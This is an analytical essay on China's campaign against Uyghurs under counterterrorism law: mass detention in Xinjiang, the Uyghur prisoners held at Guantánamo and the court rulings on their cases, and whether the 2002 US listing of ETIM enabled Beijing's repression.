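These figures are not evidence that 9/11 set off the returns. In the first documented case, in 1997, Pakistan handed over a group of Uyghurs, and the Chinese authorities summarily executed them. Most cases came after 2013, by which time many more Uyghurs were leaving China and journalists were paying more attention to them.

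Many of the people counted were never sent back, either. The Oxus Society's *Great Wall of Steel*, which extends the count to January 2022, lists 1,574 cases, of which 424 were deportations, extraditions or other transfers to China. Returns have continued. In February 2025 Thailand sent back 40 Uyghur men it had held for more than ten years.

### The Interpol notice

Interpol, the international police organisation, gave Beijing another way to reach Uyghurs abroad. Its red notices ask police worldwide to find a person and, if their law allows, arrest them pending extradition. Three of the eleven people on the 2003 list already had red notices, and China had asked for more, according to DefenceTalk's *China vows to step up intl anti terror cooperation*.

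Isa was under a red notice for more than a decade. Germany gave him citizenship and never extradited him, but the notice still disrupted his travel. India withdrew his visa in 2016, and Italian police briefly detained him in Rome in 2017 when he was on his way to speak at the Senate.

Interpol's constitution forbids it to get involved in political matters. Interpol deleted Isa's notice in February 2018, even though its president at the time, Meng Hongwei, was also China's vice-minister of public security. The safeguard worked, but very slowly for a case in which the public charge named no crime.

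### Extremism in law

On 29 December 2001 China's legislature raised the penalty for leading a "terrorist organisation" from between three and ten years in prison to between ten years and life, but still did not define the term. Beijing included the text in its report to the UN committee that monitors how states carry out Resolution 1373. It could therefore use the amendment both against Uyghur dissidents and as proof of international cooperation.

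China first defined terrorism in detail in its Counterterrorism Law of December 2015. Dunst quotes a wider definition, which matches a 2014 draft of the law and covers "any thought, speech, or activity" that uses violence, sabotage or threats for aims such as stirring up ethnic hatred or splitting the state. The legislature improved the final version by dropping "thought" and the reference to splitting the state. But it kept "advocacy" in the definition and told the authorities to root out extremism as the ideological basis of terrorism.

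Xinjiang's government turned this instruction into detailed rules, which took effect on 1 April 2017. Under its regulation on "de-extremification", the signs of extremism include:

- wearing a face veil, or making others wear one
- growing an "irregular" beard or choosing a name in order to spread religious fanaticism
- refusing state radio and television
- applying the idea of halal to things other than food
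- marrying or divorcing by religious rite without registering it
- keeping children out of state schools
- deliberately undermining family-planning policy

The regulation also covers forcing people to take part in worship and driving neighbours of other faiths out of their homes, which most governments would punish. But nothing listed above involves violence, and much of it is ordinary religious practice.

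Officials had controlled religion in Xinjiang long before they talked much about terrorism, but the reason they gave for it changed. In November 2001 a teacher in Khotan told a news agency that her school was pressing students not to fast during Ramadan, and she linked this to events in Afghanistan.

### Mass detention

In May 2014, after the attacks in Kunming and Urumqi, Beijing launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against violent terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *Eradicating Ideological Viruses* (2018), based on interviews with 58 former residents of Xinjiang, reports that formal arrests tripled compared with the previous five years. Around the same time, the Party secretary of a justice department suggested that some 30% of Uyghur villagers were "polluted by religious extremism" and needed "concentrated education", a share too large for him to have meant only terrorists.

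From spring 2017, the authorities held very large numbers of people in camps without trial. Sayragul Sauytbay, a former kindergarten principal, told a court in Kazakhstan in July 2018 that officials had sent her to teach in a camp with 2,500 inmates, which she called "a prison in the mountains". The historian James Millward recounted her story in ChinaFile's *'Reeducating' Xinjiang's Muslims* (2019) and wrote that there might be as many as 1,200 camps holding up to a million people.

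The estimate of a million detainees was first based on thin evidence. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a network of activists, extrapolated from interviews with eight Uyghurs from different villages. The German researcher Adrian Zenz used a leaked table of detainees that nobody could fully authenticate, and later raised his estimate to as many as 1.8 million. Defenders of Beijing have attacked both methods, with some justification.

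Later evidence made a total of this size more believable. Satellite images showed hundreds of new or enlarged compounds with walls and watchtowers, and police files leaked in 2022 included photographs of detainees. The Associated Press found from a leaked list that courts had imprisoned about one in 25 people in Konasheher County on terrorism-related charges. The exact number of people held in the camps is still unknown, but it was very probably at least in the hundreds of thousands.

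Police chose many of the detainees with the help of a computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flagged people for officials to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that officials used with the system and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours or often leaving by the back door. According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", where they were locked up without a criminal case, and held 706 on criminal charges.

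On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang. The office found that China had committed serious human rights violations there while applying its policies against terrorism and extremism, and it criticised the laws' vague terms. It concluded that the detentions might amount to "international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", as quoted in the Council on Geostrategy's *The 'People's War on Terror' in Xinjiang*. The American government had accused China of genocide, but the UN office did not. China called the assessment disinformation, and that October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 not to debate it.

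Outsiders know less about the current situation because the authorities have closed some camps or turned them into prisons, and few witnesses can leave. SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) used recent images to track changes to the camps. *Persecution of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* (Vu, 2026) compiled reports of torture, forced labour and state-imposed birth control. In August 2026 Human Rights Watch described a decade of repression that amounted to crimes against humanity, and Chinese Human Rights Defenders complained that Chinese officials had still faced no serious scrutiny at the UN.

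### Beijing's replies

Beijing says its campaign is lawful, preventive and effective. The first two claims appear in chapter titles of the State Council Information Office's 2019 white paper, *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang*.

The legal claim is weak even under Chinese law. Xinjiang's government did not write the "training centres" into its regulation until October 2018, about a year and a half after the mass detentions began. China's law on legislation also allows only the national legislature to authorise taking away a person's liberty, so a regional regulation could not have authorised the detentions.

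Beijing has a better argument about prevention. Some of the attackers of 2013 and 2014 had no criminal record or known organisation, so police who waited for a crime would have been too late. Other countries also try to steer people away from violent extremism, but they mostly work with volunteers, convicted prisoners or people whom somebody has a specific reason to fear. According to the white paper, Xinjiang had arrested 12,995 terrorists since 2014 and punished 30,645 people, more than twice as many, for illegal religious activities. Those figures don't include people held in the camps.

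The claim that Beijing's measures worked is the hardest to dismiss. Xinjiang has had no major reported attack since early 2017. Reports can be incomplete. Officials said nothing publicly for about two months after a September 2015 attack on a coal mine near Aksu. Still, a long series of large attacks would be hard to hide, and the police measures probably did prevent some attacks.

This does not show that the authorities needed to detain so many people, because locking up a large share of a region's young men would reduce almost any kind of violence. The crackdown also did not closely follow the level of violence. In January 2004 a deputy Party secretary in Xinjiang urged officials to "strike the first blow" against separatists, extremists and terrorists, three months before the chairman boasted that there had been no attacks for years. If officials treat both attacks and the absence of attacks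 as reasons for a crackdown, no period of peace would end it.

### The Yining seminar, August 2026

On 4 August 2026 China held an international counterterrorism seminar in Yining, which Uyghurs call Ghulja. It drew about 100 officials and scholars from 24 countries and regional organisations, including Russia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and the African Union, according to China Daily's *Seminar stresses intl cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026). The organisers included Xinjiang's foreign affairs office and the World Muslim Communities Council, whose chairman, Ali Rashid Al Nuaimi, is an Emirati politician.

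Xu Guixiang of the foreign affairs office said that there had been no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang for nearly a decade, but that forces abroad were still trying to infiltrate it online and across the border. He promised closer cooperation through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and other groups, including on "cyberspace governance". Zhai Jun, China's special envoy for the Middle East, wanted stronger controls on new technologies to keep terrorists from misusing them. He also blamed "double standards" for weakening cooperation, as reported in *Internationale Vertreter beraten in Xinjiang über neue terroristische Bedrohungen* (2026).

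Al Nuaimi praised Xinjiang for winning the trust of local people and said that he had visited many families there. Such visits are poor evidence of that trust. Amnesty warned in 2004 that people in Xinjiang who told outsiders about abuses risked detention and torture, and a family talking to a guest of the government in 2026 would have had at least as much reason to be careful. But his support matters to Beijing, because a prominent Muslim politician is better placed than a Chinese official to answer the charge that China is persecuting Muslims.

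China has little trouble finding counterterrorism partners. In October, more than 320 representatives of 62 countries and international organisations attended a forum run by the People's Armed Police in Beijing, Xinhua reported in *Int'l counter-terrorism forum opens in Beijing* (2026).

In Yining, the foreign guests toured an exhibition on the fight against terrorism and extremism and said that other countries could learn from Xinjiang. According to *2026年反恐国际研讨会在新疆伊犁举行* (Sun and Sun, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, participants also complained that certain countries, by which they did not mean China, were stretching and abusing the concept of terrorism for political gain.

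## The Uyghur prisoners at Guantánamo

The main exception to the secrecy around US–China counterterrorism contacts is the US detention of 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo Bay. Chinese officials questioned the prisoners there, and the American case against them relied partly on intelligence that may have come from Beijing. Their lawyers eventually brought that intelligence before judges.

### From Tora Bora to Cuba

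The best-documented prisoner is Huzaifa Parhat, who told the FBI that he had left China in May 2001 because of forced abortions, high taxes and the seizure of Uyghurs' land. According to *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, he reached a Uyghur camp in the Tora Bora mountains of Afghanistan that June. He stood guard, helped build a house, and learned to take apart and clean a Kalashnikov rifle and a pistol. He said he wanted to fight only the Chinese government, and that Hasan Mahsum was a leader at the camp.

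American aircraft destroyed the camp in mid-October. Parhat and 17 other unarmed Uyghurs fled to Pakistan, where villagers fed and sheltered them and then, around December, handed them to Pakistani officials, who gave them to the American military. Kan adds that the Pakistanis lured them into a mosque to hand them over. They may have done it for money. At a hearing published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Interrogation vs. Congressional Oversight* (2009), Representative Dana Rohrabacher said the United States had been offering $5,000 each for suspicious people.

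The Americans flew Parhat to Guantánamo in June 2002. The following year a military officer who reviewed his case recommended releasing him on conditions. By late 2003, according to Kan, the Pentagon had reportedly decided that it could release 15 of the 22 Uyghurs. It judged that five had been in the wrong place at the wrong time and that the other ten were low-risk men whose enemy was China. It classed the remaining seven as "enemy combatants", its term for people it could hold without charge as part of the war.

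### The Chinese visit

In September 2002, a few weeks after the United States listed ETIM, Chinese officials spent seven to ten days at Guantánamo. Representative Bill Delahunt told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the officials questioned all 22 men.

One of the men, Abu Bakker Qassim, remembered the visit taking place in October. The journalist Worthington (2009) reproduced his statement in *Three Uighurs Talk About Chinese Interrogation At Guantánamo*. In it, Qassim said that the American military had told the prisoners a few months in advance that the Chinese were coming, and that the prisoners had pointed out that the Americans had promised to keep their identities confidential. If Qassim remembered the interval correctly, the two governments were arranging the visit in the same months that they were discussing the listing, but he was recalling events from almost seven years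 earlier.

The prisoners said that the Chinese officials threatened them, and that the Americans had given the officials the prisoners' files, including their real names and those of their families in China. Rohrabacher said that American soldiers had held the men in place while the officials photographed them.

Delahunt stressed that all 22 told consistent stories, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the men had had years to compare their memories. But the Pentagon did not deny the visit. It told Fox News that foreign delegations came to check that their citizens were being treated humanely and to help the Americans understand who the prisoners were.

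Delahunt found the first reason absurd in China's case, and it is hard to disagree. The second is more believable, since the Americans knew little about these men, but it meant relying on information from the government they had fled. The Pentagon would not let Delahunt and Rohrabacher see the same prisoners, saying that questioning them was not part of Congress's job.

Rohrabacher supported the Guantánamo prison and the use of physical force in interrogating terrorists, but he apologised to the Uyghurs and wanted to know which officials in Washington had approved the visit.

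### What the inspector general found

In May 2008 Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, published a report on what FBI agents had seen of interrogations at Guantánamo and elsewhere. According to ABC News' *U.S. Soldiers Did 'Dirty Work' for Chinese Interrogators*, one agent had reported that a Uyghur prisoner and a translator told him that just before Chinese interrogators questioned them, the Uyghurs had gone without food, gone without sleep for long periods, and spent hours in the cold.

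Fine testified to Delahunt's subcommittee two weeks later. According to Kan, he said American military interrogators had worked with the Chinese and had woken the prisoners every 15 minutes the night before. She treats this as confirming what Amnesty International alleged in 2004.

The agent had not seen the treatment himself, so "confirmation" is a little strong. In his written testimony, *The Role of the FBI at Guantanamo Bay*, Fine (2008) also explained that his office had made no final judgement on misconduct by anyone outside the FBI, because it could not reach all the military witnesses. But numerous FBI agents told his office that they had witnessed the "frequent flyer program", in which the military repeatedly disturbed prisoners' sleep to lower their resistance to questioning. The Uyghurs' account is probably true, because it matches a practice that FBI agents saw.

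### Four documents without sources

In 2004 the Pentagon set up tribunals of three officers to decide whether each prisoner was an enemy combatant. Parhat's tribunal met on 6 December. He had no lawyer, he had to leave before the officers looked at the classified evidence, and the officers had to presume that the government's evidence was genuine and accurate unless it was rebutted.

Nobody claimed that Parhat belonged to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, so the government had to establish three things:

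1. Parhat was part of ETIM or supported it.
2. ETIM was associated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban.
3. ETIM was engaged in hostilities against the United States or its coalition partners.

China did not count as a coalition partner, so a plan to fight the Chinese government was not enough. The tribunal ruled against Parhat anyway, though it admitted seeing no source document showing that he had joined ETIM or committed a hostile act against the United States. It called him "an attractive candidate for release" and urged the government not to send him back to China by force.

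Parhat appealed, and in June 2008 three judges of the D.C. Circuit overturned the decision. Judge Merrick Garland, later the US attorney general, wrote the opinion, which left the first point open. The evidence on that point came mostly from Parhat and other Uyghur prisoners, so the judges at least knew who had made the statements.

The evidence for the other two points came mainly from four classified documents, one from the State Department and three from parts of the Defense Department. The documents described things ETIM had "reportedly" done or was "suspected of" doing, and almost never identified who had reported or suspected them. Garland objected that neither the tribunal nor the court could judge whether a claim was reliable without knowing its source.

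The government answered that several of the claims appeared in at least three documents. Garland replied with a line from Lewis Carroll's poem *The Hunting of the Snark*: "What I tell you three times is true." Many of the passages used identical wording, which suggested that later authors had copied earlier ones and that they might all come from one source.

The government also argued that the two departments would not have put unreliable claims in intelligence documents. Garland said this came "perilously close" to treating whatever the government said as true. He added that the hedging in the documents suggested that the departments themselves had doubts.

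Parhat's lawyers argued that several key claims originally came from the Chinese government. The judges found that he had offered "substantial support" for this and for his view that China's reporting on Uyghurs was not objective. The details are still blacked out in the public version of the opinion, so outsiders cannot tell which claims the judges meant. Garland also suggested that some claims might have started as guesses by Uyghur prisoners, which interrogators' reports then stated as certain.

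The court found good reason to suspect that Chinese claims had entered American intelligence, but it did not establish that they had. The suspicion is easier to believe because the Treasury had already reused China's casualty figures in its case against ETIM. The intelligence documents may have repeated Chinese claims in a similar way. An official in one agency could have written down a claim with the word "reportedly" and left out the source. If officials in two other agencies then copied it, three American agencies would have seemed to agree.

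The judges also faulted the government's handling of the evidence. The government had relied on an interview with a second prisoner, Akhdar Basit, who had heard that the Taliban gave the Uyghurs their camp. But it did not show Parhat's tribunal the evidence from another prisoner's hearing that the camp was older than Taliban rule. By the time of the appeal, the government had released Basit as no longer an enemy combatant, though he had trained with weapons at the same camp.

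The judges decided only that they could not rely on the evidence in front of them, and they let the government choose whether to release Parhat, transfer him, or hold a new tribunal with better evidence. The ruling did not clear ETIM. Other evidence points to some contact with al-Qaeda, such as the account by Mahsum's deputy of a meeting with bin Laden.

The government did not try again. On 30 September 2008 the Justice Department conceded that none of the 17 Uyghurs still at Guantánamo would count as enemy combatants. The government probably had little more evidence to offer. It may have been protecting its sources, but that is less likely because the court's rules allowed it to show highly sensitive material to the judges alone.

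### "Not whether petitioners should be released, but where"

The men had won their case but had nowhere to go, because the US government had ruled out sending them to China. On 7 October 2008 Judge Ricardo Urbina, of the federal trial court in Washington, ordered the government to release all 17 into the United States. Uyghur families near the capital had offered to house some of them, and religious groups in Tallahassee, Florida, had offered to help others settle there. The same day, China called the men suspected terrorists and demanded that the United States hand them over.

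The appeals court blocked the order a day later at the Justice Department's request. The department had argued that the men had received "military training". According to Kan, this undercut American diplomats who were telling other governments that the men were harmless, and the envoy in charge had to cancel a trip.

Different judges on the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reversed Urbina's order in *Kiyemba v. Obama* (2009). Judge Raymond Randolph accepted that the evidence did not make the men enemies of the United States, and wrote that the question was "not whether petitioners should be released, but where". But he held that only Congress and the president can decide which foreigners enter the country, and that the constitutional guarantee of due process did not protect foreigners at Guantánamo, which is not American soil. He relied on a 1953 case in which the Supreme Court let the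 government keep a man on Ellis Island although no other country would take him.

Judge Judith Rogers agreed that Urbina had acted too soon, because he had not checked whether immigration law allowed the government to detain the men. But she rejected Randolph's reasoning. The Supreme Court had ruled in June 2008 that prisoners at Guantánamo could challenge their detention before a judge, and she thought that right meant little if the judge could not order anyone's release. Human Rights Watch (2009) pointed out that, in practice, a prisoner could prove that the government had no right to hold him and still stay at Guantánamo until the government chose to move him.

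The Uyghurs appealed to the Supreme Court. In March 2010 the Court sent the case back without deciding it, partly because other countries had by then offered to resettle them. The D.C. Circuit then reinstated its 2009 opinion.

American judges therefore exposed weak evidence, but only in 2008, and even then they could not free the men it had been used against. That July, five weeks after the Parhat ruling, a senior Pentagon official, Eric Edelman, told Congress that there was no plan to let the Uyghurs into the United States. His reasons were that many had trained at a camp run by ETIM, that ETIM had received money from al-Qaeda, and that it was on two American terrorist lists. The 2002 terrorist listing thus still helped to keep out the Uyghurs, most of whom the Pentagon had judged releasable years before.

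### Finding somewhere to go

The Bush and Obama administrations refused to give the men to China. Their officials expected the Chinese authorities to mistreat them, and the United States had signed the UN Convention against Torture, which forbids sending anyone to a country where he is likely to face torture. Secretary of State Colin Powell said in August 2004 that "the Uighurs are not going back to China", but Kan cites press reports that the State Department considered sending them back instead of letting them settle in the United States. From September 2005, a court order also required the government to give 30 days' notice before removing Parhat, which would have given his lawyers time to object.

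By July 2008 American diplomats had approached more than 100 countries, and only Albania had accepted anyone. China demanded that Albania extradite the five men it had taken, and Albania refused. In June 2009 the Chinese foreign ministry said it opposed any country taking the rest. Fear of Beijing probably put many governments off, but so did Washington's refusal to let the men in. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators in April 2009 that it was difficult to persuade other countries to take men whom the United States called harmless but would not take itself. In May both houses of Congress voted to ban spending on releasing any Guantánamo prisoner into the United States.

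All 22 men eventually found somewhere to live.

| Year | Destination | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Albania | 5 |
| 2009 | Bermuda | 4 |
| 2009 | Palau | 6 |
| 2010 | Switzerland | 2 |
| 2012 | El Salvador | 2 |
| 2013 | Slovakia | 3 |

Palau, a Pacific island state that recognises Taiwan instead of Beijing, offered to take all 17 men who were still at Guantánamo in 2009, but some of them doubted that it could protect them from China. Switzerland took two brothers. One had developed mental health problems at Guantánamo, and the other would not leave without him.

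The United States refused for more than a decade to hand the men over, despite repeated Chinese demands and a personal request from Hu Jintao. The refusal did less to protect their relatives in Xinjiang, because if the prisoners' account of the files is right, Beijing had known since 2002 who those relatives were. The last three men left for Slovakia in December 2013, ten years after the Pentagon had reportedly judged most of the group fit for release.

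## Whether the American listing changed what China did

The United States protected 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo from Beijing, but its critics say it did much greater harm to the millions of Uyghurs in Xinjiang by listing ETIM in August 2002, because the listing enabled the repression that followed. A milder view is that the listing made the repression easier to defend abroad but did not cause it. A third possibility is that Beijing would have acted and argued in much the same way without the listing.

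The effects of the listing are easy to confuse with those of the wider war on terrorism, which had begun eleven months earlier. If Beijing changed its behaviour in the autumn of 2001, the 9/11 attacks may explain the change, but the order Armitage signed in August 2002 cannot.

### The case that the listing enabled the repression

Dolkun Isa, then president of the World Uyghur Congress, told Radio Free Asia in 2020 that China "took full advantage" of the American listing and "launched a wholesale attack on the entire Uyghur population". Sean Roberts offers the most detailed account of how this could have happened. Alpermann summarises his argument as a chain of events:

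1. After 9/11, Beijing relabelled Uyghur separatism as terrorism with links to global jihad.
2. The label dehumanised Uyghurs as a whole, so the state and Han society discriminated against them more.
3. Some Uyghurs eventually fought back, and a few of their attacks really were terrorism.
4. From 2014 Beijing responded with a harsh security campaign, which provoked more resistance.
5. In 2017 it began the mass detentions.

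Roberts considers the American and UN listings essential, because they partly endorsed Beijing's story at the start of this chain. But Beijing had already told that story in January 2002, and the Chinese legislature had raised the penalties for terrorism in December 2001. Alptekin (2002) wrote on 30 July, in *China continues to use the war against international terrorism to persecute Uighurs*, that the authorities had arrested more than 3,000 Uyghurs and executed almost 30 since 9/11. These figures come from an exile leader and may be too high, but if they are even roughly right, a large wave of arrests came before the listing.

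The link between the label and the violence is also uncertain. The Urumqi riots of 2009 grew out of a brawl that June at a toy factory in Guangdong, in southern China. According to Feng, the factory had brought in several hundred Uyghurs to work among nearly 16,000 Han. False rumours spread that some of them had raped two Han women, and in the fighting that followed two Uyghurs were beaten to death and more than 120 people were injured, most of them Uyghurs. The rumours were about rape and theft rather than terrorism. Years of official talk about terrorism may have made Han workers more willing to believe them, but nobody has shown this.

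Comments Roberts made to Radio Free Asia in 2020 raise another problem for his theory. He said he did not think Chinese policies were "really about counter-terrorism anyway". He thought Beijing wanted to settle and develop the region as it saw fit, without Uyghurs being able to object. If he is right, Beijing had its motive long before 2001, and the listing could at most have made it easier to act on.

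### How the UN listing binds other countries

The argument that the listing enabled repression is stronger outside China, because the UN listing has legal force there. The Security Council set up its sanctions list under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give orders to every member state. Once the sanctions committee adds a name, all governments must freeze the group's money, keep out listed individuals and stop arms from reaching anyone listed, even if no national court has heard evidence against them.

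The listing names a group but leaves each government to decide who belongs to it. A government that wants to please Beijing can accept China's word that a man is a member and present his deportation as obedience to the Security Council, even though the listing does not require any country to arrest a Uyghur or hand him over to China.

Governments could detain Uyghurs or return them to China without the American listing. In March 2002, five months before the listing, Amnesty International reported that China had been asking a number of countries since December to return Chinese nationals captured in the Afghan war or held nearby. It also noted reports that Uyghurs had disappeared after police detained them in Pakistan and Nepal, apparently at China's request. Resolution 1373 had also given governments a reason to expel alleged terrorists since September 2001, without specifying who the terrorists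 were.

The listing probably made some returns easier to justify. It is much harder to name one that would not have happened without it.

### What Beijing did before and after 2002

Those who think the listing made little difference point first to the 1990s, when Chinese courts were already sentencing Uyghurs at public rallies, sometimes to death. Kan describes one in April 1997, attended by more than 5,000 people, where a court sentenced 30 people over the Ghulja unrest, three of them to death. In July that year, another court passed nine death sentences in front of more than 4,000 people. A rally in 1998 drew more than 20,000.

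They also point to the gap of about 15 years between the listing and the start of mass detention in 2017. In that time, riots broke out in Urumqi in 2009, Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party in 2012, and attacks on civilians followed in 2013 and 2014. Chen Quanguo, who had previously run Tibet, became Party secretary of Xinjiang in 2016, and the crackdown began soon after he arrived.

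The trials after the 2009 riots support this view. Chinese officials blamed the riots on terrorists, separatists and Rebiya Kadeer, and by January 2010 courts had passed 26 death sentences. But Kan notes that the charge was "violent attacking, smashing, looting, and burning", not terrorism. More than seven years after the listing, Beijing was presenting the riots to the world as terrorism, but it did not need terrorism charges to execute people.

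Despite the long gap, the listing might have had a slow effect, by helping the government get used to treating an entire people as suspects over 15 years. But the longer the gap, the more other causes are possible, and the events of 2009 and 2014, and the two new leaders, all seem more likely causes.

### A threat from abroad?

Greitens, Lee and Yazici (2020) proposed another cause for Beijing's change of strategy in 2017 in the journal *International Security*, and summarised it in *Understanding China's 'Preventive Repression' in Xinjiang*. Other scholars had suggested growing unrest, a tougher policy of assimilating minorities, or Chen's arrival. The three political scientists thought these explanations were incomplete, and argued that Beijing had come to fear that Uyghurs who had joined militant networks abroad would bring terrorism home.

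They call Beijing's response "preventive repression". If officials believe that terrorism stems from religious extremism, and that they cannot tell who will become an extremist, they may conclude that the only safe course is to change how everybody thinks. That would explain why police detained people who had done nothing violent, and why the camps concentrated on indoctrination.

The researchers compared what Party leaders and official sources said about the threat with events abroad. Between 2014 and 2016, Uyghurs made contact with militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and in 2015 and 2016 groups linked to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State threatened China. The researchers also used secret speeches by Xi that the *New York Times* obtained in 2019. In one, Xi warned that Uyghurs with "real-war training in Syria and Afghanistan" could attack Xinjiang at any time.

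*Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide*, a 2020 essay in the *Made in China Journal*, is the main critique of the study. It objects, among other things, that Xi gave the speeches in April and May 2014, so he could not have been reacting to contacts reported later that year or to threats made in 2015 and 2016. The objection is correct about the events the three researchers cited, but it does not refute their theory, since Uyghurs had been going to Syria since 2012. The harder problem for the theory is that Xi was already worried in 2014 but the mass detentions began three years later, and Chen's arrival fits that timing better.

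The critic also points out that the researchers set aside Chen's role partly because nobody outside the Party knows who made the decision or why. Their own explanation has the same problem, because it relies on what officials said, and officials who wanted to justify a crackdown would have talked about foreign terrorists whether or not they feared them. The researchers conceded that China's perceptions might be inaccurate and its public rhetoric "instrumental".

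Another objection is that the study concentrates on measures that look like counterterrorism. Officials in Xinjiang also destroyed graves, stopped schools from teaching in Uyghur and encouraged Uyghur women to marry Han men. These measures fit an attempt to end the Uyghurs' existence as a separate people better than they fit counterterrorism. The objection has less force against the researchers' claim that fear of foreign networks was one "significant factor" in the change of strategy. Beijing could have wanted to assimilate Uyghurs for decades but started locking them up in such numbers only because of a new fear.

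The American listing mattered little to China's 2017 decision under either explanation. If the study is right, China acted out of a fear that came from Syria and Southeast Asia more than a decade after the listing. If the critic is right, the Party was pursuing assimilation for its own sake.

### Cover without cause

Bill Drexel, who reviewed Roberts's book for the Oxus Society, praises its history of the region but rejects as "tenuous" the claim that the American war on terror "largely facilitated" the repression. He thinks Chinese nationalism and older ideas about civilising the frontier are more likely causes. He writes that Beijing has long abused words such as "re-education", so a stricter definition of terrorism would probably not have held it back.

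Beijing's treatment of other groups supports Drexel, because it suggests that China did not need the terrorist label to repress people. No government has listed a Tibetan terrorist organisation at Beijing's request, but China has repressed Tibetans severely. It crushed Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, without any foreign terrorist threat to point to. Alpermann notes that the recent crackdown in Xinjiang also extended to Kazakhs and Kyrgyz, whom Beijing never described as a terrorist threat.

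The listing might still have given Beijing cover by reducing foreign criticism. Human Rights Watch had feared from the start that Beijing would win "at least silence" abroad, and in December 2002 it complained that Washington had given "credence" to Beijing's claims about al-Qaeda.

Foreign criticism of China's conduct never stopped entirely. In September 2002, the month of the UN listing, the departing UN human rights chief, Mary Robinson, said China was using the war on terrorism to excuse brutal treatment of dissent in Tibet and Xinjiang, as VOA reported. In 2007 the US House of Representatives made much the same charge in a resolution. After the 2009 riots, China faced particular criticism in Muslim countries such as Turkey, even though ETIM had been on the UN list for nearly seven years.

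Beijing did better abroad later, when it had less American support. It won the UN Human Rights Council vote of October 2022 two years after Washington had dropped ETIM from one of its terrorism lists. China's economic and diplomatic weight explains that result better than the 2002 listing does.

The evidence therefore best fits the view that the listing gave China cover, though probably less than Beijing's critics suggest. The cover helped most in the first few years, when China was weaker and cared more about American opinion.

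### Warnings from Washington

American officials foresaw the danger and tried to limit it, mostly by talking. On 19 October 2001, Bush gave his warning about persecuting minorities at a news conference with Jiang in Shanghai. It takes up part of one sentence in the transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2001), between a passage on economic freedom and a remark about Taiwan. Bush attached no condition to the warning. Jiang did not respond to it in public, but spoke about common interests and said that disagreements were normal.

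At a briefing later that day, a reporter asked whether other countries might use the same pretext as the United States to act across borders. The official replied that Bush and Jiang had discussed the importance of "not equating every separatist movement with terrorism", and said the American case was so clear-cut that this was "not a danger from our point of view" (White House, *Press Briefing by A Senior Administration Official*, 2001). The same day, Democracy Now! (2001) reported that China had executed three members of Muslim minorities for political crimes.

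Bush gave a fuller warning to 500 business leaders at the same summit. He said that no government should use the war as an excuse to persecute minorities, and that ethnic minorities must know that their mosques, churches and temples belonged to them. According to WWRN's *Bush warns leaders against persecution of minorities*, he did not single out any country. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, recorded that he had also declined to endorse Beijing's description of Uyghur separatists as terrorists. Ten months later his government listed a Uyghur group, which must have made the warning harder to take seriously.

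Lorne Craner went further in a December 2002 speech to students at Xinjiang University (U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, *Craner Says Government Can't Ignore Human Rights in War on Terrorism*, 2002). He said he had watched the Pentagon burn from his office window and understood why some Americans wanted to forget about human rights. But he thought doing so would be wrong in principle and bad for security, because "repression breeds terrorism and terrorism provokes more repression". In the speech, he also called for Rebiya Kadeer's release.

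Craner's speech long anticipated Roberts's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. It was also close to the advice that Greitens and her colleagues later gave Washington, to raise China's treatment of Uyghurs as a counterterrorism issue because Beijing might listen to that more than to talk of human rights. Craner's experience is not encouraging. Chinese officials told him that releasing Kadeer "would not be possible at the moment" and refused to let him meet her, according to Radio Free Asia's *Senior U.S. official says China won't free Uyghur businesswoman soon* (2002). Kadeer stayed in prison until 2005.

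China agreed to invite the leaders of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom for the first time, and Craner welcomed the agreement in a statement on 20 December. The invitation was a concession to Craner, but a much smaller one than a change of policy in Xinjiang would have been. Human Rights Watch had called his trip "damage control" before he spoke.

Washington did not say in any of these warnings what it would do if Beijing ignored them. It kept the listing, the FBI office and the intelligence talks whatever happened to the Uyghurs, so Beijing could ignore the warnings without consequence.

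### The refusal to list anyone else

Washington's refusal to list any more Uyghur groups worked better. Kan found that by 2010 the United States had turned down every other group China targeted, including the exile organisations on the 2003 wanted list.

A listing would have cut the exile groups off from their American supporters. Because they were not listed, the World Uyghur Congress, successor to one of them, was able to hold its general assembly in the US Capitol's visitor centre in May 2009, where six members of Congress spoke. Bush met Kadeer in Prague in 2007 and at the White House in 2008.

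Washington's refusal to accept the rest of China's list succeeded because Washington could carry it out alone, whereas Bush's and Craner's warnings depended on what Beijing did. The refusal protected Uyghur politics in exile but could do nothing for people in Kashgar. It also suggests that the listing would have done more harm if Washington had accepted the whole list.

### After the 2020 removal

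If the listing had been enabling the repression, removing it might have made some difference, so Pompeo's October 2020 order to remove it offers a rough test.

It is hard to see any effect in Xinjiang. China closed some camps and converted others into prisons, but it had begun doing so before the order. On 1 July 2026 a national law on "ethnic unity and progress" came into force, which the government says is meant to build a shared national identity. Tibetan and Uyghur representatives told a UN meeting that the law gives legal cover to forced assimilation, according to Arab News' *China's new ethnic unity law legalizing cultural 'erasure', minorities warn at UN* (2026). If they are right, Beijing can now pursue much of the same policy without mentioning terrorism.

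Chinese rhetoric has changed little. Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026) reports that China's envoy Sun Lei told the Security Council in August 2026 that the world must stop the "three forces" from exploiting new technology. On 11 September, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, he named ETIM alongside the Islamic State. Xinhua's *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026) reports that he said Syria and Afghanistan should fight every group "designated by the Security Council". Beijing has relied on the UN listing instead of the American one.

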